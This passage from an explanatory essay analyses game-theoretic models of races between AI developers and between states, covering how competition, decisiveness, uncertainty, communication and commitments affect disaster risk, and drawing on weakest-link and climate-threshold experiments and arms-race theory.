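The results differ because restraint against a reckless rival reduces the risk slightly in the two-state model but not at all in Polborn's. When enmity is very low in the two-state model, that small reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning, so mutual recklessness stops being an equilibrium. In Polborn's model, even the smallest prize is enough to keep everyone at maximal looseness once they are there.

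This result depends on all players facing the same critical level. Suppose instead that two players' technologies fail independently, each with a 37% chance of disaster at maximal looseness, so the combined risk is again 60%. If one player gave up the race and made its technology perfectly safe, the risk would fall to 37%. With a prize of 0.1, that player's expected payoff would rise from −0.58 to −0.37, so maximal looseness would no longer be an equilibrium.

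The better assumption depends on the source of the danger. A common critical level suits a danger inherent in the technology, such as a training method that either does or doesn't produce AI systems people can control, while independent failures suit accidents caused by one developer's carelessness. A race is less likely to have a maximally reckless equilibrium if the danger comes mostly from such accidents.

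### The number of players

Polborn finds that adding rivals can make a race less reckless, unlike a fishery, which suffers as more boats arrive. In the linear example, a sole developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. The lowest equilibrium risk is greatest with two players and falls as more join.

Each player in Polborn's race bears the full loss from a disaster, no matter how many others suffer it too. In a fishery, by contrast, each boat bears a smaller share of the damage it does when there are more boats. Loosening safeguards slightly is also less likely to decide the race when there are many rivals.

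The finding has a condition because adding players also has an opposing effect, giving each a smaller chance of the prize and so a little less to lose in a disaster. Polborn's proof requires that no player value the prize at more than 1. A player at that limit would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for the prize or a disaster, a bet Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse. If the prize were worth 2 and α were 3, the lowest risk would be higher with three players (44.4%) than with two (42.9%).

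The table again uses a prize of 0.1. Its last column shows how confident a player must be in each rival to choose the safest equilibrium's level over maximal looseness, with a disaster risk of 60%. This assumes the rivals decide independently between the same two levels.

| Players | Lowest risk, α = 3 | Lowest risk, α = 30 | Required confidence in each rival, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 4% |
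| 3 | 6.1% | 40.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38.0% | 39% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% | 65% |

Extra players help less than Polborn's formula implies. For ten players and an α of 30, the formula gives a lowest risk of 21.1%, but it only rules out gains from loosening slightly. From that level, a player could make its technology 10% looser. This would raise the disaster risk to 23.2%, but it would also raise the player's chance of winning, if there is no disaster, from 10% to 66%. That gain far outweighs the added risk, so 21.1% isn't an equilibrium. The table uses Polborn's stricter condition, that no player can gain from loosening by any amount. Two players is still the worst case in these examples, but adding more helps only modestly when decisiveness is high.

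Adding players makes the safest equilibrium safer, but the last column shows that it also makes that equilibrium harder to reach. One reckless player is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. With two players, restraint is worthwhile even if the rival is very likely to be reckless, but with ten, each rival has to be fairly trustworthy.

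*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper co-written by Polborn, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, AI firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms leads the industry to put more of it into speed, which raises the risk of disaster once one of them succeeds. The effect of the number of competitors thus depends on what they compete with. Neither model alone is a sound basis for promoting or preventing mergers between AI companies.

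### Whether players settle on the best equilibrium

In Polborn's model, each player's odds of winning are the same in every equilibrium where all players loosen safeguards equally, so all of them, even the keenest, prefer the safest of these equilibria.

Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer for the view that they wouldn't. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Hirshleifer studied public goods whose amount depends on the smallest contribution, and called this the weakest-link rule. A standard illustration is the flood defences around a low-lying island, where the lowest stretch of wall determines whether the island floods. Safeguards in Polborn's race follow the same rule, because the player with the loosest safeguards sets the risk for everyone.

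Under a weakest-link rule, each person is willing to match the other's contribution up to a personal maximum. Any pair of equal contributions up to the lower maximum is an equilibrium. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, places the outcome at the top of this range, which is the best equilibrium. Polborn adds that if players moved in turn, each seeing the earlier moves, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

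The required confidence of 4% seems to support Hirshleifer. When α is 3, a player who holds back while its only rival loosens its safeguards as far as possible loses only about 0.02, because the rival has created nearly all the danger and the prize is small, whereas a needlessly reckless player loses about 0.54. Even when α is 30, the required confidence is only 10%.

But a player may suspect only that its rival will relax its safeguards slightly, not that it will abandon them. At the safest equilibrium, a player that loosens its own safeguards slightly gains as much as it loses if the rival holds firm. If there is any chance that the rival will loosen too, the player expects to gain more than it loses, because matching the rival's looseness adds no danger. A player therefore needs 100% confidence that its rival will hold firm to stay at the safest equilibrium.

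At a looser level with disaster risk *r*, two players with a prize of 0.1 each need a confidence of (α/42) × (1 − *r*)/*r* that the other won't take a further small step before they have reason to stop loosening. When α is 3, the required confidence falls from 64% at a risk of 10% to 50% at 12.5% and 29% at 20%. Two players who each saw a 50% chance of the other taking a small step would therefore have reason to go on loosening until the risk reached 12.5%, almost double the lowest possible. When α is 30, they would have reason to continue until it reached 58.8%, just below the 60% risk at maximal looseness. In a decisive race, mild distrust can therefore raise the risk from the minimum nearly to the maximum, even though neither player ever expects the other to behave recklessly.

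### Experiments on the weakest link

Experimenters have repeatedly tested whether people find the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Each person received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

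Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. If all the others choose the same number, a player gains nothing by choosing a different one, so each of the seven numbers is an equilibrium. Everyone earns the most in the equilibrium where all choose 7.

In the large groups, many people began by choosing high numbers. Within a few rounds, the lowest number was 1 in every group, and most players then chose 1 too. When the same two people played together repeatedly, nearly all pairs settled on 7.

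The payoffs help explain the difference. A player choosing between 7 and 1 needs to be 50% confident that everyone else will choose 7. In a pair, that is only one person, but in a group of 15 it takes about 95% confidence in each of the 14 others, if they decide independently. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what other players will do. He argues that the usual refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain it.

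Hirshleifer's claim therefore holds up much better for pairs than for large groups. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for it when players moved in turn, but only partial support when they chose simultaneously. A race between AI developers has elements of both situations, because companies can see each other's released products but not the safeguards on systems still in development.

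Letting players talk before they choose is one of two methods that have had some success in helping large groups coordinate. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), groups of ten played a game in which everyone lost €15 unless each member contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens. Without communication, three in ten groups succeeded. When players first exchanged non-binding pledges and proposals, nine in ten did, and 77% of players contributed exactly what they had pledged. Carlsson and colleagues caution that earlier research found communication less helpful in larger groups.

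The other is to start small. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that some groups that began as pairs and slowly added members kept choosing high numbers after growing to twelve, as long as the newcomers had seen the earlier rounds. Groups that started with twelve members fell to the lowest number. An agreement on AI safeguards might start with two leading developers and admit others later. However, Weber's newcomers could not harm the group before they joined, whereas a developer outside an agreement can already set the disaster risk for everyone.

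### Experiments with an unknown threshold

Players in Polborn's race don't know how much looseness would cause a disaster. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) examines a similar problem, in which countries want to avoid a catastrophic climate tipping point but don't know where it lies. In Barrett's theory, countries can easily coordinate to avoid a known tipping point if the benefits are high enough relative to the costs, but coordination typically collapses if its location is uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't affect coordination in the theory.

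*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found experimental evidence for this theory. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation break down. In the experiment, 500 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

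The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150. Suppose the members of a group contribute equally, and together give enough to be safe whatever the threshold is. A player who then withholds one of the expensive chips saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost return, but the chance of losing €15 rises by one divided by the width of the range. Withholding the chip therefore raises the player's expected earnings if the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

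Up to that width, the players are in an assurance game with a safe equilibrium. Beyond it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is for every player to contribute nothing.

| Threshold | Safe equilibrium? | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 80% |
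| 140 to 160 | No | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | No | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it was 140 to 160, no group had any chance. This small increase in uncertainty ruined cooperation because it eliminated the safer equilibrium, not because the groups failed to coordinate.

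These results don't transfer directly to Polborn's race, because no amount of caution by one player there compensates for another's loose safeguards. The threshold behind these results applied to the group's total contribution, so one player's extra chips could make up for another's missing ones.

Carlsson and colleagues ran the version that most resembles the race. Besides a known threshold of 15 tokens per person, they tested an unknown one between 10 and 20, which everyone still had to reach. In theory, this uncertainty should not undermine the safer equilibria. If all the others contribute the same amount between 10 and 20, a player does best to match it, since contributing less reduces the whole group's chance of success.

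In practice, most groups failed to reach the safer equilibria, even though they existed here. The average chance of success fell from 90% to 15% even though players had exchanged pledges. Without pledges, it was 2%. Average contributions hardly changed, but a few people contributed very little. One player in twenty gave nothing, and at that rate a random group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one such player.

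When Carlsson and colleagues applied the threshold to the group's total instead, uncertainty made no significant difference, which conflicts with Barrett and Dannenberg's results. Carlsson and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their players mostly keeping their pledges. They suggest that the five practice rounds in the earlier experiments may have taught players not to trust one another.

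A known threshold also gives players an obvious number to agree on. Rivals in Polborn's race would have no such number, because the safest stable level depends on decisiveness, the danger of the technology, and the keenest player's prize, which the others may not know.

Rivals may not even know the odds. In the experiments described so far, every number in the range was equally likely, and the players knew it. Dannenberg, Löschel, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, found that groups did particularly badly when the probabilities were unknown as well, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) mentions other research that found no significant effect. But the odds are surely unknown for advanced AI, so the laboratory results with known odds may be optimistic.

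Research can sometimes narrow the uncertainty while a race is under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with groups of six who contributed over ten rounds. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups contributed that much, compared with 30% when players knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

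In two further versions, players received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 had little effect, with 40% of groups reaching $120. A warning that it was between $108 and $132 raised the figure to 70%. With ten groups in each version, the improvement over 30% wasn't statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups given the more precise warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

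### What a prize for winning changes

None of these experiments offers a prize for beating the other players, which matters most for the findings on communication. In van Huyck and colleagues' game, a person who intends to choose 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, so gains nothing by misleading them. But in a race, by Aumann's reasoning, a player who intends to loosen its safeguards has a reason to falsely promise restraint. Clark and colleagues' finding that agreements are fragile under such incentives is therefore a better guide to a race than the success of pledges in weakest-link games.

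Communication can even do harm when there is something to win. Carlsson and colleagues mention an experiment by Timothy Cason and others in which two groups competed, and letting members talk within their own group made the outcome less efficient. If the same holds for a technology race, better coordination inside each company or country could make the race between them fiercer.

The danger that a few careless players pose in the laboratory should carry over to a race, because it comes from the weakest-link rule and not from the prize. If anything, a prize adds to the danger, because a player who gives too little in the laboratory saves some money, while one who does so in a race may win it.

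Polborn's race also has a counterpart to Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line. Suppose that safeguards are known to be safe up to some level of looseness, and that the critical level is equally likely to be anywhere in a range above that level. Two players with a prize of 0.1 can then both stop at the safe level, with no disaster risk, if the width of the range is at most 42/α times the safe level. That limit is 14 times the safe level if α is 3, but only 1.4 times if α is 30. In a more decisive race (a higher α), researchers would therefore have to locate the critical level more precisely before rivals who trusted each other could avoid disaster risk altogether.

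## Race models with a single equilibrium

Some race models have only one equilibrium, so the risk gap is zero and the danger comes from the payoffs rather than from failed coordination. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the best-known such model, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Their technical report became a journal article, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and several other papers build on its model.

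### When the best performer always wins

Each team has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. If the winner chose a safety of *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning with an AI that works is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

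Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.9. If both choose full safety, the leader wins without danger and gets a payoff of 1, while the laggard gets 0.1. But the laggard can overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which raises its expected payoff to almost 0.7, so mutual full safety is not an equilibrium.

The leader can regain first place by cutting its safety, and the laggard can then undercut it again, until overtaking no longer benefits the laggard. When the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard gets (1 − *e*)*s* by accepting defeat and just under *s* minus the lead by overtaking. Accepting defeat is at least as good once *s* has fallen to the lead divided by enmity *e*, here 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. In general, the leader's safety is the smaller of this ratio and 1.

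The disaster risk in the example is therefore 67%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.33 and the laggard's is 0.03, so each would get three times as much if both chose full safety. Both know this, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, neither can act on it. The risk would be 40% if enmity were 0.5, and zero if enmity were 0.3 or less.

Armstrong and colleagues do not prove that this is the only equilibrium, and their rules allow others. The laggard's safety here is 0.03, but since it loses anyway, it could choose 0 and be no worse off. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead (if ties go to the leader), and the risk would be 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the possible risks run from 40% to 70%. However, the riskier equilibria require the laggard to choose a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win with it. A laggard that saw even a slight chance of winning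 by luck would choose more safety.

### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. A state whose performance is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/[1 + exp(−*md*)], where *m* is decisiveness. They prove that when capabilities are public, there is exactly one equilibrium in which neither state randomizes, for every *m* above zero. As *m* grows, luck matters less and the leader's safety approaches Armstrong and colleagues' ratio, so even a little luck is enough to remove the extra equilibria.

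The next table applies their formulas to the same example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning if performance is 0.1 higher | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 23% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 68% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 73% |
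| No luck | 100% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |

When luck decides most of the outcome, cutting safety gives too small an advantage to be worthwhile. The risk falls slightly in the last row because the laggard, which takes the fewest precautions, can no longer win. So for public capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is extremely high than when it is extremely low.

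They find a historical parallel in the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates converged, the Americans became secretive and spent heavily to speed up their work. The parallel is loose, since the outbreak of war also changed what the scientists thought was at stake.

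Luck leaves a single equilibrium because a state responds to extra safety from its rival by adding some of its own, but less than the rival added. Suppose two states are level, with an *m* of 5 and an enmity of 0.9. Each would choose a safety of 0.26 if it were certain its rival would take no precautions, and 0.81 if it were certain of its rival's full safety. For each unit of safety its rival adds, a state's best choice of safety rises by 1 minus the product of enmity and its own chance of losing, which is always less than one unit.

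Optimistic expectations therefore do not keep safety high. A state that expects full safety from its rival chooses a safety level of 0.81, a rival that foresees this chooses 0.68, and so on down to 0.44. If the states start with pessimistic expectations, the same reasoning raises safety to 0.44. The disaster risk is 56% whatever the states initially believed, as long as each works out how the other will respond.

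Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. The risk is higher in these races because each state's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to take them.

### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

What teams know about capabilities can change the risk even when a race has only one equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting safety.

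Their formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams with an enmity of 0.9 and no luck.

| Maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks. But a weak team can win only against another weak team, and such pairings quickly become rare as the maximum capability rises. When all capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones. They become rare more slowly, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the lower half of the table.

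Luck can reverse this ranking. In an example with a maximum of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and safer when below 6. When capabilities are public, both sides in a close race know that a small cut in safety could change the result. If luck makes such a cut less effective, both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less, because they don't expect the race to be so close. So whether governments should reveal how advanced their programmes are depends on how decisive the race is, which they may not know.

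The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are suggestive at best. After Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States raced to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this race to hidden capabilities, which let the leader believe it was behind. They attribute the space race to visible capabilities, because the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two sides were close.

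But both races involved the same two countries at the same time, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was an intercontinental missile, so it is hard to say which kind of information the Americans were responding to. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how much safety it gave up.

The number of teams also matters. With a maximum capability of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 44% to 78% when no team knows any capabilities, and from 63% to 81% when every team knows all of them. Adding players has the opposite effect in Polborn's model, where a player with loose safeguards endangers itself whether it wins or loses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. A team with four rivals probably won't win, so it risks less by cutting safety.

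### Racing for something with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is below a critical size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but in larger markets firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

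An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to reach AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, in which every firm loses 1, and otherwise wins a prize worth 0.4. The expected value of being first is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3, or −0.02, so a firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it first with the same risk, the firm's expected value is −0.3, so it races to be first. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the authors, gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

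These payoffs form an assurance game if firms cannot change how they divide resources between speed and safety. If every rival stopped, a firm would then get 0 by stopping too and −0.02 by going on. But a firm without rivals could move resources from speed to safety. If that cut the chance of disaster to 10%, building AGI would be worth 0.26, and the firm would start again. An agreement to stop would then break down even among firms that trusted each other completely. It would also break down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model if the critical market size is more than one firm, because a sole developer would then expect to gain from AGI.

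That argument rules out a general halt, but there could still be two equilibria in which all the firms race, one faster than the other. In their abstract, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues refer to "the equilibrium allocation between speed and safety" without stating whether it is unique or selected from several. It is therefore safer to treat their model as evidence that crowded markets raise risk than as evidence that the risk gap is zero.

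The critical market size also matters for policies that limit computing power or other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it when the number is above. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make the race more dangerous.

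### Why some races have one equilibrium and others several

The number of equilibria depends largely on how strongly a player responds to its rival's caution. A player doesn't respond at all in the prisoner's dilemma and responds less than one for one in the race with luck, so each has a single equilibrium. In Polborn's model, a player matches its rival's looseness exactly over a wide range, so every level in that range is an equilibrium. In an assurance game, a small increase in confidence that the rival will show restraint can move a player all the way from risk-taking to restraint, so mutual risk-taking and mutual restraint are both equilibria.

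How each side responds to its rival depends partly on where the danger comes from. In the model of two states, holding back hardly reduces the danger from a reckless rival, so a state that expects recklessness has a strong reason to be reckless too. In the races studied by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., a very careful rival is easy to overtake, so each side has a reason to take less care exactly when the other is most careful.

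Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that Armstrong and colleagues' race is static, meaning that everyone chooses once and nobody can respond to a rival's observed actions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms advance until they decide to stop for good, and the chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone.

Suppose a firm can increase its future profits by 5% with another year's work, at a 3% risk of losing them all. The firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk rises to 6%, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh regard the first situation as a problem of competition and the second as one of coordination. The coordination problem largely disappears when each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped. A firm that stops at the right moment knows its rival will see this and stop too, so the firms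 don't continue much past that point in any equilibrium.

However, if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster will eventually happen. Neither firm finds it worthwhile to stop first, because it expects the other to keep racing for too long before noticing. Seeing a rival's conduct can therefore make a race safer even when knowing its capabilities would make it more dangerous.

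Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. More transparency doesn't always help at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that can quickly detect a stop may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first.

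Reassurance is usually useless when no safer equilibrium exists, but the low-trust case is an exception. The safer equilibrium is missing there because of what the firms believe about each other, so evidence that the rival is rational could restore it without any change in the payoffs.

### Promises, commitments and changes to the payoffs

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, the payoffs rule out the safer equilibrium. Reassuring the laggard that the leader is careful can make matters worse, because the laggard then expects to gain more by cutting corners. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.9, the laggard gains nothing by overtaking a leader whose safety is 0.33, but it gains 0.15 if the leader's safety is 0.5, and 0.6 if it is 1.

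A binding commitment from the laggard would work better. If the laggard committed to a safety of 0.7 or more, the leader could choose full safety and still win. Both would then get three times their equilibrium payoffs. The laggard would have to be unable to break the commitment, because doing so would raise its payoff from 0.1 to almost 0.7.

When luck matters, either side may gain by committing itself to safety. In the earlier example of two level states with an *m* of 5, suppose one commits to full safety. The other responds with a safety level of 0.81, and the disaster risk falls from 56% to 14%. The committed state wins only 28% of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.34, and its rival's rises to 0.61. UChicago Harris reports a similar finding from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety.

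Such a commitment has to hold for the whole race, because once the rival has settled on a safety of 0.81, the committed state would do better to cut its own to 0.68.

The other approach is to change the payoffs. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model so that every firm pledges to give away part of its profits if it wins. How well the pledge works depends on what the firms think of the causes that receive the money. The table assumes they consider donating all the profits to these causes 20% as bad as a disaster. The lead is again 0.3 and enmity 0.9.

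| Share of profits pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.26 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The pledge makes defeat less painful, so the laggard has less reason to overtake. The leader gives up most of its profits but is much more likely to survive and enjoy the rest. However, the choice of causes is crucial. If the firms disliked them as much as a rival's victory, a 50% pledge would reduce the risk only to 63%, and the leader would refuse to sign because its payoff would fall to 0.20.

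Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only if every competitor joins, so that a firm risks nothing by signing before the others. Enforcing the pledge is harder than getting firms to sign it, because the winner would have a strong incentive to keep the money and might by then be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to collect it.

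## Arming out of doubt about the rival

In Fudenberg and Koh's low-trust case, firms lose the safer equilibrium because each suspects that the other will never stop. Arms race researchers have long studied this kind of suspicion, and in some of their models it can prevent restraint even when very few rivals warrant it.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis starts with states that are satisfied with the status quo. No authority can enforce agreements between them, so a policy that benefits a state if others cooperate may bring disaster if they don't. He compares these states to the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. The security dilemma is that when a state arms to protect itself, it makes other states less safe, which gives them a reason to arm too.

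Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm, exploiting others gains them little, mutual cooperation benefits them greatly and mutual hostility harms them greatly. Each of these conditions lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. He also expects the security dilemma to be milder when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

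If both governments know they are in a stag hunt and both prefer mutual restraint, it is not obvious why they would fail to achieve it. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, read Jervis as attributing this failure to irrationality, and offer an explanation in which neither government makes a mistake.

### How doubt spreads from one type to the next

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, which may be financial, political or psychological, but not its rival's. In this invented example, each state's cost *c* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9. A state gains 1 if it alone arms and loses 10 if only its rival does.

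| Payoff to a state with cost *c* | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 0 | −10 |
| Arm | 1 − *c* | −*c* |

Game theorists call each possible cost a type. One type in nine has a cost below 1, and a side of that type arms whatever its rival does, because the gain from arming alone exceeds the cost. A side of any other type would rather stay unarmed if it were sure its rival would too.

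Mutual restraint is never an equilibrium when the states' costs are private, but if both states knew each other's costs, it would be one whenever both costs were at least 1, which happens 79% of the time.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*. Arming is then the better choice if the state's cost is below 1 + 9*p*. The state knows that a rival with a cost below 1 will arm whatever it expects, so *p* is at least 1/9, and arming is better for any state with a cost below 2. Both states can work this out, so *p* is at least 2/9, and arming is better for any state with a cost below 3. Each further step raises this cutoff by 1, until even a state with a cost of almost 9 arms.

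The only equilibrium is therefore a certain arms race. Each side pays its cost, 4.5 on average, and gains no advantage over the other.

A state with cost *c* will stay unarmed only if it is at least (10 − *c*)/9 confident that its rival will too. For a state with a cost of 5, that threshold is 56%. If it worried only about rivals with their own motive to arm, it would be 89% confident and would stay unarmed. It arms because it must also allow for rivals that arm out of fear, including fear of the state itself.

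Thomas Schelling described such a spiral in 1960. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Baliga and Sjöström's model doesn't include a shared disaster. Its equilibria differ in how likely the states are to arm, and an equilibrium with less arming is safer only if the new weapons make a disaster more likely.

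### How broad the doubt has to be

Everyone can end up arming even when the chance that a rival is truly aggressive is tiny. With costs still spread evenly from 0 to 9, lowering the gain from arming alone from 1 to 0.1 leaves only 1.1% of types that would benefit from arming against an unarmed rival, yet everyone still arms. The chain does need enough types at each step to frighten the next into arming.

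Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. For every possible cost, the share of types with that cost or less, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, must be at least as large as the cost. In the example, 5/9 of types have a cost of 5 or less, and 5/9 × 10 is about 5.6, which is above 5. An even spread of costs satisfies the condition whenever the loss exceeds the highest cost.

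If low costs are rarer, the chain can stop almost at once. Suppose the share of types with a cost below *c* is (*c*/9)², and the gain from arming alone is again 1. About 1.2% of types then arm whatever they expect the rival to do, much as before. But fear of these types now leads only those with costs below 1.11 to arm, which in turn leads only those with costs below 1.14 to arm, and the process settles at a cost of 1.15. In this equilibrium, each side arms with a probability of only 1.6%. Universal arming is also an equilibrium, so the states could again fail to coordinate on the safer one.

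The safer equilibrium also survives if there are only two kinds of state. Andrew Kydd's 1997 model has greedy states that want war and security seekers that want peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. Suppose one state in nine had an arming cost of 0.5 and the rest had a cost of 5. The chance of meeting a greedy rival would justify arming only at costs below 2, so the others would hold back. A chain reaction of arming requires some states with costs between those two levels.

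Restraint can break down even when each side is almost certain that its rival isn't an aggressor, but only if each is also very unsure how reluctant the rival is to arm. If both sides knew that their costs of arming were probably close to 5, restraint would remain an equilibrium.

If only one government were open about its motives, that could still bring most of the benefit of both being open. Suppose one state's cost becomes public and turns out to be at least 2. There is then an equilibrium in which that state stays unarmed and its rival arms only if the rival's own cost is below 1. In the original example, this would allow mutual restraint 69% of the time, compared with 79% if both costs were public.

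The argument depends on the players reasoning through many steps. A state with a cost of 8.5 arms only after following the chain for nine steps, and only if it expects its rival to follow it almost as far. Governments that stopped after two steps would arm only if their costs were below 2. Perhaps they would reach the same outcome more slowly, by watching each other arm over several years, but the model has only one round.

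The single round is itself a limitation. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. Weapons programmes take years, and a government that sees a rival start one may be able to catch up. Quick detection should make holding back less dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race between firms.

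### Why talk can work without enforcement

Suppose each state can send a non-binding message before deciding whether to arm. By Aumann's reasoning, every type of state should then send the most reassuring message, so neither side would learn anything from the exchange.

If states with a low cost of arming admitted to being hawks and the rest called themselves doves, a hawk's admission would frighten its rival into arming. The hawk would therefore do better to lie and call itself a dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if messages only separate states below a single cost level from those above it.

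They find another equilibrium in which the types at both ends send the same message and those in the middle send a different one. With costs from 0 to 9, a loss of 10 and a gain of 0.1, it works as follows:

- "Very tough" types, with costs below about 1.79, say they are doves and then arm.
- "Fairly tough" types, with costs from 1.79 to 2.17, say they are hawks. They stay unarmed if the rival is also a hawk, and arm if it is a dove.
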